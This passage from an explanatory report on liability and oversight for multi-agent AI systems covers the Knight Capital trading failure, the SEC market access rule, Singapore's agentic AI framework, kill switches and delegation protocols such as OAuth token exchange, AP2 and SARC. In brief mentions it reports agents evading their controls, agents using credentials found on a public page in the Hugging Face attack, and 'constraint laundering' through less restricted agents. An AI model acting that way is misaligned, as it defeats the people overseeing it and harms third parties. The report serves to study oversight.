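The directive would apply if the same kind of mistake destroyed something private. Suppose the shop also prints photo albums, and customers link their online photo libraries to it. A customer cancels an album, and the orchestrator sends a storage firm's agent the library's number instead of the album's. The agent deletes the library, which held the customer's only copies. A specialist charges €900 to recover them.

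The customer can sue the vendor as manufacturer of the orchestrator. Deleting a whole library after a request to cancel one album looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. The vendor built the storage firm's agent into its product, so it has to pay whether the defect was in the orchestrator or in that agent, and the customer doesn't have to read a trace to find out which.

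The storage firm would argue that the vendor's design supplied the wrong number. The vendor would reply that a safe storage agent requires confirmation before deleting a whole library. If a court finds both products defective, the customer can collect the full €900 from either company. Methods for tracing a failure to one agent become useful only afterwards, when the two companies divide the compensation between them.

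The shop's liability is less certain. If it presents the assistant as its own product, it could count as a manufacturer, but a court would first have to decide whether letting customers chat with the assistant amounts to supplying it. If the vendor is outside the EU, the customer can also sue the importer or the vendor's EU representative.

The integrator therefore carries the main burden under both laws. The integrator is the vendor for the photographs, but it is the shop for the instalment plan if the shop turned a customer-service product into a system for judging credit.

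### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A customer would be harder to help if the shop's agents wrongly refused them credit. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the lost money or opportunity, and the customer has no credit contract to enforce. The AI Act lets regulators fine the provider, but the money doesn't go to the customer.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 partly for cases like this. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The directive would have helped claimants recover any loss that national law already recognised, but it wouldn't have created new kinds of compensation.

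In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics thought the proposal largely duplicated the Product Liability Directive, which by then had its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. They also objected to adding another law while companies were still preparing for the AI Act. Supporters, including Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, feared that victims would face different rules of proof in each member state. Medsker and Virmani see the withdrawal and the Omnibus as parts of the same regulatory retreat, while companies are rapidly deploying agents.

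The charge of duplication is fair for injuries and for damage to property or private data, but weak for credit, recruitment and other decisions where the damage is financial or discriminatory. These are among the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk. Even under the proposal, though, the rejected customer would have had to show that a particular company was at fault, which could have been the hardest part when three firms' agents were involved in one decision.

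EU data protection law may offer the customer a better route to compensation, since it already covers financial loss and distress caused by unlawful use of personal data. If several companies took part in the same use and are responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it. A company avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible, so the company, rather than the customer, would have to produce the trace.

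## A precedent from stock trading: Knight Capital's order router

A regulator can sometimes hold a company accountable by examining whether it had proper checks in place, without working out which component failed. American securities law has taken this approach to automated trading since 2011. The best-known case involves Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight's order router sent millions of unintended orders.

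The router did part of an orchestrator's job. It split up tasks, sent the parts elsewhere and was supposed to track the results. It was not AI in today's sense, because it followed fixed rules that programmers had written and could not interpret a request or make a plan.

### Parent orders, child orders and a missed server

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the failure. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains that the router split "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's trading system into "child" orders for exchanges and other trading venues. For a parent order to buy 1,000 shares, for example, the router might have sent a child order for 400 shares to one venue and another for 600 to a second.

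Power Peg, an old feature of the router, had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to replace the Power Peg code with the new code, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

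When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight lost more than $460 million on the shares it had bought and sold by mistake.

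### Warnings and limits that stopped nothing

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent a group of Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Knight also had several safeguards that might have limited the damage.

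| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The router created the faulty orders afterwards |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212 |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders |
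| A screen showing the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and ran late at busy times |

The third safeguard came closest to stopping the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a limit that actually blocked orders would have stopped the router in under a second.

The first has a close parallel in AI systems. A company that screens its customers' requests before they reach the orchestrator, but not the actions its sub-agents then take, runs its checks too early.

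### The market access rule

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. At the time, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks on the way. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

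The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker with access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. The broker's system must reject an order that would put the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they seem to be duplicates.

These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may buy the software from another firm, as long as that firm is independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. Even then, the broker remains fully responsible for whether the software works. At least once a year, the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

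Some brokers had other brokers as customers, and objected that they could not supervise those brokers' customers, whom they had never met. The SEC partly agreed, and lets a broker assign some checks, such as those that depend on knowing the investor, to another registered broker by written contract. The broker may not assign the financial limits, and it remains responsible for the checks it assigns.

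The New York Stock Exchange explained this strictness by saying that an exchange has to be able to hold a specific party responsible for each order, and that working out first who was behind the order would be impractical. A customer whose request has passed through three companies' agents has much the same problem.

### Answering for missing checks

Knight made at least four errors that would each count as decisive. It could have prevented the failure by deleting the old code in 2003, testing that code in 2005, choosing a new flag or updating the eighth server. Under the earliest-error rule from the failure-attribution experiments, the decisive error would be keeping the old code in 2003, which seems a poor basis for deciding who should answer for a failure in 2012.

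The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate checks at the point where orders left the router, had no firm-wide limit that could block orders, and gave its staff too little guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It dated the violation from July 2011, when brokers first had to comply with the rule. That was more than a year before the accident, so a broker can break the rule before anyone has lost money.

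The rule also avoids questions about intent. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* summarises an argument by Joe Hall, a partner at the firm, that securities law generally depends on establishing who decided what, and why. This is difficult when AI agents act for long periods without direction. Hall's later article, *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, prompted by the July 2026 attack, asks what could stand in for intent if no person is behind a financial crime. A duty to maintain checks is a good candidate, at least for civil penalties, because a regulator can test compliance without establishing what anyone intended.

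However, the rule requires "reasonably designed" controls rather than imposing strict liability, so a broker with good controls could have an accident without breaking it. The rule also does not compensate anyone. Knight paid a $12 million penalty to the US Treasury, and investors who had traded at distorted prices that morning got none of it. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

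Knight's trading loss hurt the company far more than the penalty, which was less than 3% as large. According to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Other firms bailed it out, and it later merged with one of them, Getco. Brokers therefore have a strong reason to install limits even without a penalty. A company whose AI agents mainly harm other people has less reason to do so, so a similar rule for agents would probably need larger penalties.

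The annual certificate did little good. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the company had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than certifying that its controls complied. The chief executive did not notice the difference, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake. The reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Naming responsible staff also does little good if nobody gives them the right information.

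Brokers still break the rule in ways that would matter for orchestration. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, criticises firms that run separate controls without looking at them together, and firms that rely on a vendor's tools without understanding how they work. It also recommends recording the price when the first child order goes out and tracking how far later ones move it.

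### What a limit can measure

Every order has a price and a size, so a program can multiply them and compare the result with a limit. An instruction such as "sort out this customer's complaint" has no comparable figure to check, because the possible harm depends on which tools the agent uses, what it finds and what it decides to do.

Some of an agent's actions can be measured, for example by the amount refunded or the number of records deleted or e-mails sent. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that trading agents plan within explicit "risk budgets", and a company could set similar budgets for these actions. Such a budget would limit an agent that tried to delete a whole database, but it would not stop one from e-mailing a confidential file to the wrong person.

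Checks like those in the market access rule would have missed the misdirected refunds in the earlier example, because each refund was for the correct amount and none was a duplicate. A cap on the weekend's total might have helped, but only if 300 refunds was unusual for the shop.

The limitation applies in the stock market too. Since May 2026, the brokerage app Robinhood has let customers connect AI agents that can place trades. Robinhood (2026) advertises spending controls and a way to disable an agent instantly. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains that, under Robinhood's terms, the customer is responsible for the agent's trades, and the agent can trade only in a separate account with money the customer has set aside. This agreement with the customer does not release a broker from its duty to check the orders it sends to an exchange. Those checks would stop an absurdly large order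 but not a foolish investment of ordinary size.

### Who controls the gateway

An exchange accepts orders only from its members or subscribers, and each order carries an identifier. A broker that checks everything sent under its identifier has therefore checked everything it is responsible for. AI agents, however, can act through web browsers, e-mail, code repositories and customer databases, which are all accessed separately, so a check on one doesn't cover the others.

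Unlike Knight's router, agents may also look for a way around the gateway. OpenAI's agents tried to evade their controls in July 2026. A company that wants a single gateway for its agents therefore has to build one and keep the agents from bypassing it.

Another difference is that Knight both ran the router and had the access to the exchanges, so the company that directed the orders also had to check them. In the refund example, the vendor's orchestrator directs the work, while the refund firm's agent makes the payment. A rule copied from the stock market would put the duty to check on whoever controls access to the payment system, which is probably the refund firm. The firm could not excuse itself by saying it had trusted the vendor's instructions. This seems sensible for payments, but the refund firm would need the payer's details to do the check, so the rule would also have to require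 the vendor to supply them.

### Gates and circuit breakers for agents

*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) stays closest to the original rule. It proposes a gate for AI trading agents that expresses a broker's price and capital limits in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and blocks any order that breaks them. The paper presents the market access rule as a response to Knight's collapse, although the SEC had adopted it 21 months earlier. The mistake matters because the rule was already in force and did not prevent the accident. A proof that orders obey the written limits is valuable, but Knight's price cap failed because it did not cover the orders in question, and a proof would not have changed which orders it covered.

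Other proposals concern whole networks of agents. Exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far too fast. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes using them in markets where AI agents deal with one another. Triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. Responses would start with mild measures, such as slowing the busiest agents, and escalate to pausing all non-essential activity until somebody had investigated.

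Circuit breakers could address effects that arise when many systems act together and that no single company's limits would catch. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports a letter in which eight members of Congress warned that many investors may rely on similar models, which would then trade the same way at the same time. Each broker would see only its own share of those orders. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England raised the same possibility. In *Agents of change* (2026), she asks whether markets need new guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, and doubts that a human could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

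An automatic response can also make things worse. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents sold their shares after a 3% loss, a common safeguard called a stop-loss. In 400 of 450 tests, the price fell by more than half after an initial shock, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits. The market access rule carries less of this risk because its checks only block orders. Designers of limits for AI agents should probably do the same, with software that blocks an action when an agent reaches its limit and leaves any remedy to a person.

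*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) goes further and calls the existing rules for algorithmic trading, including the market access rule, inadequate for autonomous systems. This is a fair criticism of what the rules cover, since the market access rule was never meant to test whether an agent had understood its task, but it is a weak reason to drop the checks that work.

### Kill switches and who may use them

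Companies have begun to sell ways of stopping agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. This partly makes up for the lack of a single gateway, because an agent usually has to log in wherever it goes. But the product can block only credentials the company knows about, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had found theirs on a public web page.

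In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend access and shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after at least ten deaths or more than $100 million in losses, or if an AI tried to conceal how to turn it off. Knight lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes, so an official who waited for the threshold would often act too late.

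Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would turn off or when its use would be justified. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order resulted in a worldwide shutdown. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, cited in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), objects that no coherent legal framework governs when the government may order such a cutoff. A broker's limits, by contrast, are set before trading starts, and the broker can explain afterwards which limit an order exceeded.

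Huxiu's commentary adds that switching off a model does not recall instructions it has already sent to other systems. OpenAI's central halt has the same limitation. The commentary favors checking each action just before it takes effect, with a cap on each payment, a delay before critical operations and independent verification of dangerous ones. The checking program would only have to judge whether an action was within limits already set, not whether the AI had gone out of control.

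## Singapore's framework and the objection to naming one person

A company that sets limits for its agents still has to decide who chooses the limits and who handles problems the limits don't prevent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations that deploy agents on both decisions, whether they build the agents or buy them. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. Version 1.5 followed in May, after more than 60 companies commented.

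Compliance with the framework is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Singapore has no legislation specifically governing AI. A company therefore faces no penalty just for ignoring the framework, and an injured customer would have to rely on ordinary law, such as contract. A court might still consult the framework when deciding what a careful company would have done.

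### Limits before deployment

The framework begins with whether a company should use an agent at all. The company should consider how likely an error is and how much harm it could do. These depend on factors such as the data the agent can reach, its freedom to plan and whether anyone can undo its actions. IMDA rates several agents that can hand work to one another as riskier than one agent following a set sequence.

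The company should then give each agent only the tools and data it needs, hold it to a fixed procedure where one exists, and prepare a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt, so an agent that must not use a tool should be unable to call it. By this standard, Anthropic's cap on sub-agents in Research was a weak control because it was written into the prompts. After testing, the company should release the agents gradually, monitor them and review changes such as a new model.

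One of the framework's case studies describes Dayos, a software company that uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

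### When agents direct other agents

IMDA calls an orchestrator with its sub-agents the "supervisor" pattern. The framework has no separate set of rules for this pattern, but several of its recommendations apply:

- Each agent should have its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically, and the company should track all identities and permissions centrally.
- Records should show whether an agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular person.
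- Permissions should be narrow, temporary and non-transferable, and nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.
- Agents should exchange structured messages instead of free text and share little memory.
- The company should test the agents together as well as separately, and log what passes between them.

Non-transferable permissions would stop an orchestrator from passing its own access to a sub-agent. But IMDA admits that current identity systems work poorly when agents start sub-agents, and it presents its advice on identity as an interim measure. Structured messages would not have prevented the misdirected refunds in the first section's example, because the wrong customer number would have fitted the required format.

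The framework's advice on identity also has a gap. Under it, a company should link each agent to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". A company could follow this advice by linking every sub-agent to the orchestrator, but the record would then lead to a person only if someone had also linked the orchestrator to one.

### Who answers, and what needs approval

Within a company, the framework divides responsibility among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data the agents may access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and security teams protect them from attack. Users follow the rules and report faults. PwC Singapore divides the work similarly for three agents that draft reports. The "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for making sure people oversee the system, while other staff answer for its design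 and for checking each draft.

Between companies, the framework relies mainly on contracts. The shop in the refund example should ask the vendor and the refund firm about security, performance and data protection, and whether they log their agents' tool calls. If the answers leave gaps, the shop should reconsider using the system or restrict what the system can do. The drug company MSD, for instance, confines an outside software supplier's agents to that supplier's own product by default. A small shop may lack the bargaining power to get the answers it wants.

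IMDA suggests four kinds of action that should wait for a person's approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job
- anything the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. If no supervisor can be reached, the system should refuse the action. A refund is a payment, so on a strict reading somebody at the shop would have had to approve all 300 refunds. Their approval would have helped only if each request had shown both who paid for the item and who would receive the money.

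The framework acknowledges that reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. It recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, because few rejections or very fast answers may mean they are approving everything. It also says that continuous human oversight of all agents' work "becomes impractical at scale".

### What users have to do

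A company should tell people who deal with its agent, such as customers, that it is an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it malfunctions. The company should also tell them what they are responsible for, which may include double-checking what the agent tells them. Employees who use agents in their work also need training to recognise common failures and to keep the skills to do the job without an agent.

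It is less clear how much blame a user should bear. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it examined make users responsible for an agent's output, however much the agent did on its own. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes using records to divide responsibility. In its worked example, the end user's share is negligible unless the user authorised the action or somebody disclosed the risk. The second approach is fairer to the shop's customers, who could not see which account number the orchestrator had sent.

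### The moral crumple zone

Some management advice goes further than Singapore's framework and says companies should name one accountable person. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published the views of a panel of AI experts. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 72% of the 29 respondents agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." The accompanying article advised companies to "Name a human accountable for every decision" and to govern the whole system, including its developers and deployer, so that responsibility remains shared.

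The vote measures what a small group of invited experts thinks about treating agents as decision makers. It is not evidence that a named person can control those agents. SmarterArticles points out that naming a person is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility, so a company might follow the first recommendation and neglect the second.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger in 2019. She called it a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the system's reputation and the companies behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the controls had signalled it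 to close. The operators, who had not designed the light, misunderstood what was happening and made the serious mistake of cutting back the cooling water.

### Workers who defend decisions they did not make

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) looked for something similar in ordinary workplaces. They spent about 90 minutes with each of 16 American workers. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management.

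In healthcare, the AI made suggestions and doctors decided, so the people who answered for a decision had also made it. In finance, an automated system approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the results. Lee and colleagues call these workers "explainers-of-record". "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one banker said. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other denied, and could not explain why. Other staff thought the system had missed important context, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster, but could do little to correct it.

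In the management group, the AI assigned shifts or made recommendations that staff normally followed. A recruiting director said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." Someone reviewing an orchestrator's requests may face the same pressure to agree, because approving needs no explanation. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking reviewers for a written reason whether they approve or reject, which would make the effort of each choice more equal.

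A multi-year field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer and colleagues, which SmarterArticles also reports, found that workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology had to defend AI decisions they had not made. The study is small, and each arrangement it describes came from a different line of work, so some of the differences between them may be due to the jobs. The researchers also heard only the workers' side, and the AI systems mostly made or recommended single decisions, without an orchestrator directing other agents.

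An article in the journal *Digital Society* applies a related idea to longer workflows. It describes a "responsibility cascade" in which, according to SmarterArticles' summary, moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of an agent's work. This is a conceptual argument, not a measurement. The article describes too little responsibility and Elish describes too much, but both can apply to the same system at different times. While the refunds were going out, the vendor and the refund firm could each have believed that the other was checking the payee. On Monday, the shop's managers might blame whoever was on duty at the weekend.

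### When it is fair to name one person

There are still good reasons to name somebody. In the sepsis experiments, teams did better when one coder had the job of checking the whole program and could change any part of it. Thompson also wanted overseers named in advance. London Business School's *Who’s in charge?* says meaningful oversight includes giving people "time, authority and understanding to stop AI when needed".

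A company could turn this into conditions to check before it names anyone:

- **Authority.** The person can refuse a request, pause one agent or halt the whole run without asking permission, and is not punished for a reasonable false alarm.
- **Information.** Each request contains the facts that would reveal a mistake, and the person can see patterns across all the agents.
- **Time.** A careful check fits into the time available, and the action waits for an answer.
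- **Skill.** The person understands the work well enough to recognise a bad request.
- **Limited blame.** The person answers for their own decisions, while the people who designed the system and set the workload answer for theirs.

Seniority does not guarantee any of this, since even Knight's chief executive signed a defective certificate. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to give overseers training and authority, but it does not set a maximum workload for them.

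### One supervisor and 50 sub-agents

Suppose a large retailer has a customer-service orchestrator with 50 sub-agents, and one supervisor approves their requests. If each sub-agent makes two requests an hour, the supervisor receives 100 an hour, or 800 in an eight-hour shift. Working without breaks, the supervisor has 36 seconds for each.

A proper check, in which the supervisor opens the order and compares the payer with the payee, might take three minutes. One person could then check only 20 requests an hour, so the retailer would need five supervisors, or one for every 10 sub-agents. Requests may also arrive in bursts, since an orchestrator can start many sub-agents at once. If all 50 sent requests together, the last would wait half an hour at 36 seconds per check, or two and a half hours at three minutes. Making the agents wait is safe, but it gives the supervisor a strong reason to hurry.

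If one request in 100 is wrong and the hurried supervisor catches half of these, four bad actions get through each shift, all with the supervisor's name on the approval. An investigator who looked at only one of them might think the supervisor had been careless, although the workload made some mistakes almost inevitable.

The checks IMDA recommends would be hard to interpret here. The rejection rate would be low both for a perfect reviewer, who would reject 8 of the 800 requests, and for one who approved everything. Response times would reflect the workload more than the person, because any reviewer would have to average 36 seconds or less to keep up. Solozobov notes that a trace can't show whether a human override was a real judgement or a formality. The retailer could learn more by occasionally inserting a deliberately faulty request that the software would block anyway, much as airports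 test screeners by adding images of fake weapons to baggage scans.

Extra time would not help if the requests lacked the right information. A supervisor who saw only prices and refund amounts could have spent an hour on each of the 300 misdirected refunds and still approved them all. The approval screen should therefore take the payer and payee from the payment records, not the orchestrator's description. It should also show running totals, since a problem may be visible only across many requests.

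The retailer could also send the supervisor fewer requests. If it divided them in the same proportions as Dayos, 60 an hour would go ahead without approval, staff would handle 10 themselves, and the supervisor would have two minutes for each of the remaining 30. A check takes three minutes, so the retailer would still have to add a second supervisor or cut the sub-agents to about 33. The proportions might not suit a retailer, though, because many of its requests would be for payments, which are hard to reverse.

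A person could also approve limits in advance. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in another of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may pay out in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director makes one decision without a queue of agents waiting, and it is fair to ask the director to defend it. A spending limit alone would not stop a payment of the right amount to the wrong person, so the retailer would still need software that matches payees with payers.

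If the retailer keeps one supervisor for all 50 sub-agents, the supervisor should answer for approving a request that was obviously wrong. But whoever decided that 36 seconds was enough should answer for the mistakes a careful person would have missed at that speed. Lee and colleagues advise organisations to settle before deployment where in the chain of decisions the AI will be used, who will be accountable for its output and what support those people will need. They also advise asking who has the authority to make these choices, and the supervisor probably does not have it.

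## Proposals for permissions and records that follow each handoff

Current identity systems work poorly when agents start sub-agents, as IMDA admits, so standards bodies, payment companies and researchers have proposed attaching permissions and records to every handoff.

Suppose a user lets an AI shopping assistant spend up to $200 on a pair of shoes. The assistant's orchestrator gives the job to a buying agent with a $150 limit. The buying agent finds a pair for $180 and tries to pay. The payment should fail, and the record should show that the orchestrator set the $150 limit. Whether both happen depends on where the orchestrator puts that limit.

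### Tokens that name earlier agents

A program usually gets access to an online service by presenting a token, a digital pass from a server that the service trusts. OAuth, a widely used set of standards, lets people give an app a token with limited access to their account instead of their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, extends this to chains of programs.

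In the shoe purchase, the orchestrator would pass its token to the buying agent along with the job. The buying agent would send that token to the server that issues tokens, prove its own identity and ask for a new token to use with the payment service. In simplified form, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "user",
  "scope": "purchase",
  "act": {
    "sub": "buying-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
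  }
}
```

The first line identifies the user, whose authority the agents are using. The outer "act" entry identifies the program acting now, and the entry nested inside it identifies the program that acted before it. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest program in the innermost one.

Under the standard, the nested entries for earlier actors are "informational only", and the payment service must base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor. The token shows that the job came through the orchestrator, but the orchestrator's $150 limit has no effect unless the server writes it into the main contents of the new token. The standard's field for permissions, "scope", is just a list of words such as "email" and "profile", so the companies would have to agree among themselves how to express a spending limit.

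Tokens can also expire quickly. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds. If the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found had lasted only a minute, they would almost certainly have expired before the agents got to them.

### Mandates that the user signs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It records the user's limits in "mandates", digital documents with a cryptographic signature that lets anyone detect later changes. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay and by what means, and the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks it before releasing payment details.

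A user who is present can approve the final basket, but one who wants the agent to buy something later signs an "open" mandate that lists conditions for the purchase. The user signs it on a screen that no AI model controls. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider compare the two mandates using ordinary software, because a language model might make a mistake or be manipulated.

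The sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* closely resembles the shoe example. The user signs a mandate for up to $200 that expires after an hour, and the agent buys a pair of sneakers for $199.

If the buying agent tried to spend $210 under such a mandate, the credential provider would refuse. It would approve $180, because it would see only the user's $200 limit. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so there is no standard place for the orchestrator's $150 limit, and the designer of the shopping assistant has to choose where to put it.

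| Where the $150 limit is | Who enforces it | What happens at $180 |
|---|---|---|
| In the orchestrator's message to the buying agent, which holds the user's $200 mandate | Only the buying agent | The payment goes through |
| In the orchestrator's software, which keeps the $200 mandate and signs each purchase | The orchestrator's software | The software refuses to sign |
| In a new $150 mandate that the user signs for the buying agent | The credential provider | The provider refuses and issues an error receipt |

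The second arrangement works because an open mandate names the key of the agent that may use it, so the buying agent cannot use the orchestrator's mandate alone. The third is the safest because a separate company does the check, but the user has to approve the purchase conditions again.

The records differ too. In the third arrangement, the credential provider's receipt has the status "Error" and gives the issuer, the time, an error code and a digital fingerprint of the mandate that the agent presented. Anyone who also has the mandates can see that the user signed for $150 and the agent for $180. In the second arrangement, the agent never presents a mandate to the credential provider, so AP2 produces no receipt. The only evidence of the attempt is whatever the orchestrator's developer chose to log.

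A refusal does not have to end the purchase, because the merchant or the credential provider can return an error that brings the user back to approve the $180 pair in person.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Besanson's SARC framework gives a general rule for limits like the orchestrator's. An agent may do only what everyone above it in the chain, and the agent itself, has permission to do. Mathematically, its authority is the intersection of all their permissions:

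authority at step k = P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ

Here P₀ is what the user allows and the other terms are the permissions of each agent in turn. In the shoe purchase, the intersection of "up to $200" and "up to $150" is "up to $150", even if the buying agent has a company card with a $1,000 limit. Adding another agent can reduce the authority or leave it unchanged, but never increase it. If the user allows only one shop and the buying agent can buy only from another, the intersection is empty and the orchestrator must stop the job.

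The rule works only if the payment service applies the reduced limit. If it checks just the buying agent's own login, the agent can spend up to $1,000.

Besanson also describes "constraint laundering", in which an agent that isn't allowed to do something asks a less restricted agent to do it. To prevent this, sub-agents inherit the restrictions of the agents above them. If a sub-agent lacks the information to apply an inherited rule, the nearest agent above it that has the information must apply it. In the first section's refund example, the refund agent didn't receive the payer's number, so the vendor's orchestrator would have had to compare payer with payee, but nobody had thought to write a rule requiring this.

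Some actions need permission from several people. A company purchase may involve the employee who wants the item, a manager and the finance department. SARC requires all of them to agree unless the designer has declared in advance that one is enough.

Under SARC, a check called the pre-action gate would refuse the $180 payment before it reached the payment service. Every entry in the trace must also carry an attribution record with six items.

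| Item in the record | The $180 attempt |
|---|---|
| The chain of people and agents | User, orchestrator, buying agent |
| The agent that chose the action | Buying agent |
| The agent that tried to carry it out | Buying agent |
| The tool | Payment service |
| The authority at that moment | Up to $150 |
| The rules checked and the results | Amount within limit: failed |

The trace is a tree with a branch for each handoff, and the orchestrator is not allowed to replace a sub-agent's entries with a summary. An investigator could follow a branch upwards and see that the limit was $200 when the user made the request and fell to $150 when the orchestrator passed the request on.

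Besanson tested a prototype on a simulated purchasing task, and it allowed no violations of hard limits when the rules were exact. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the software blocks any action that fails a check. When Besanson introduced errors into the rules or the enforcement, corresponding violations appeared. The simulation shows that the mechanism works as described, but it doesn't measure how often real companies would write the right rules.

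### Measuring how much of a chain survives

An auditor needs a way to tell whether a company's records are good enough. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures, two of which concern delegation chains.

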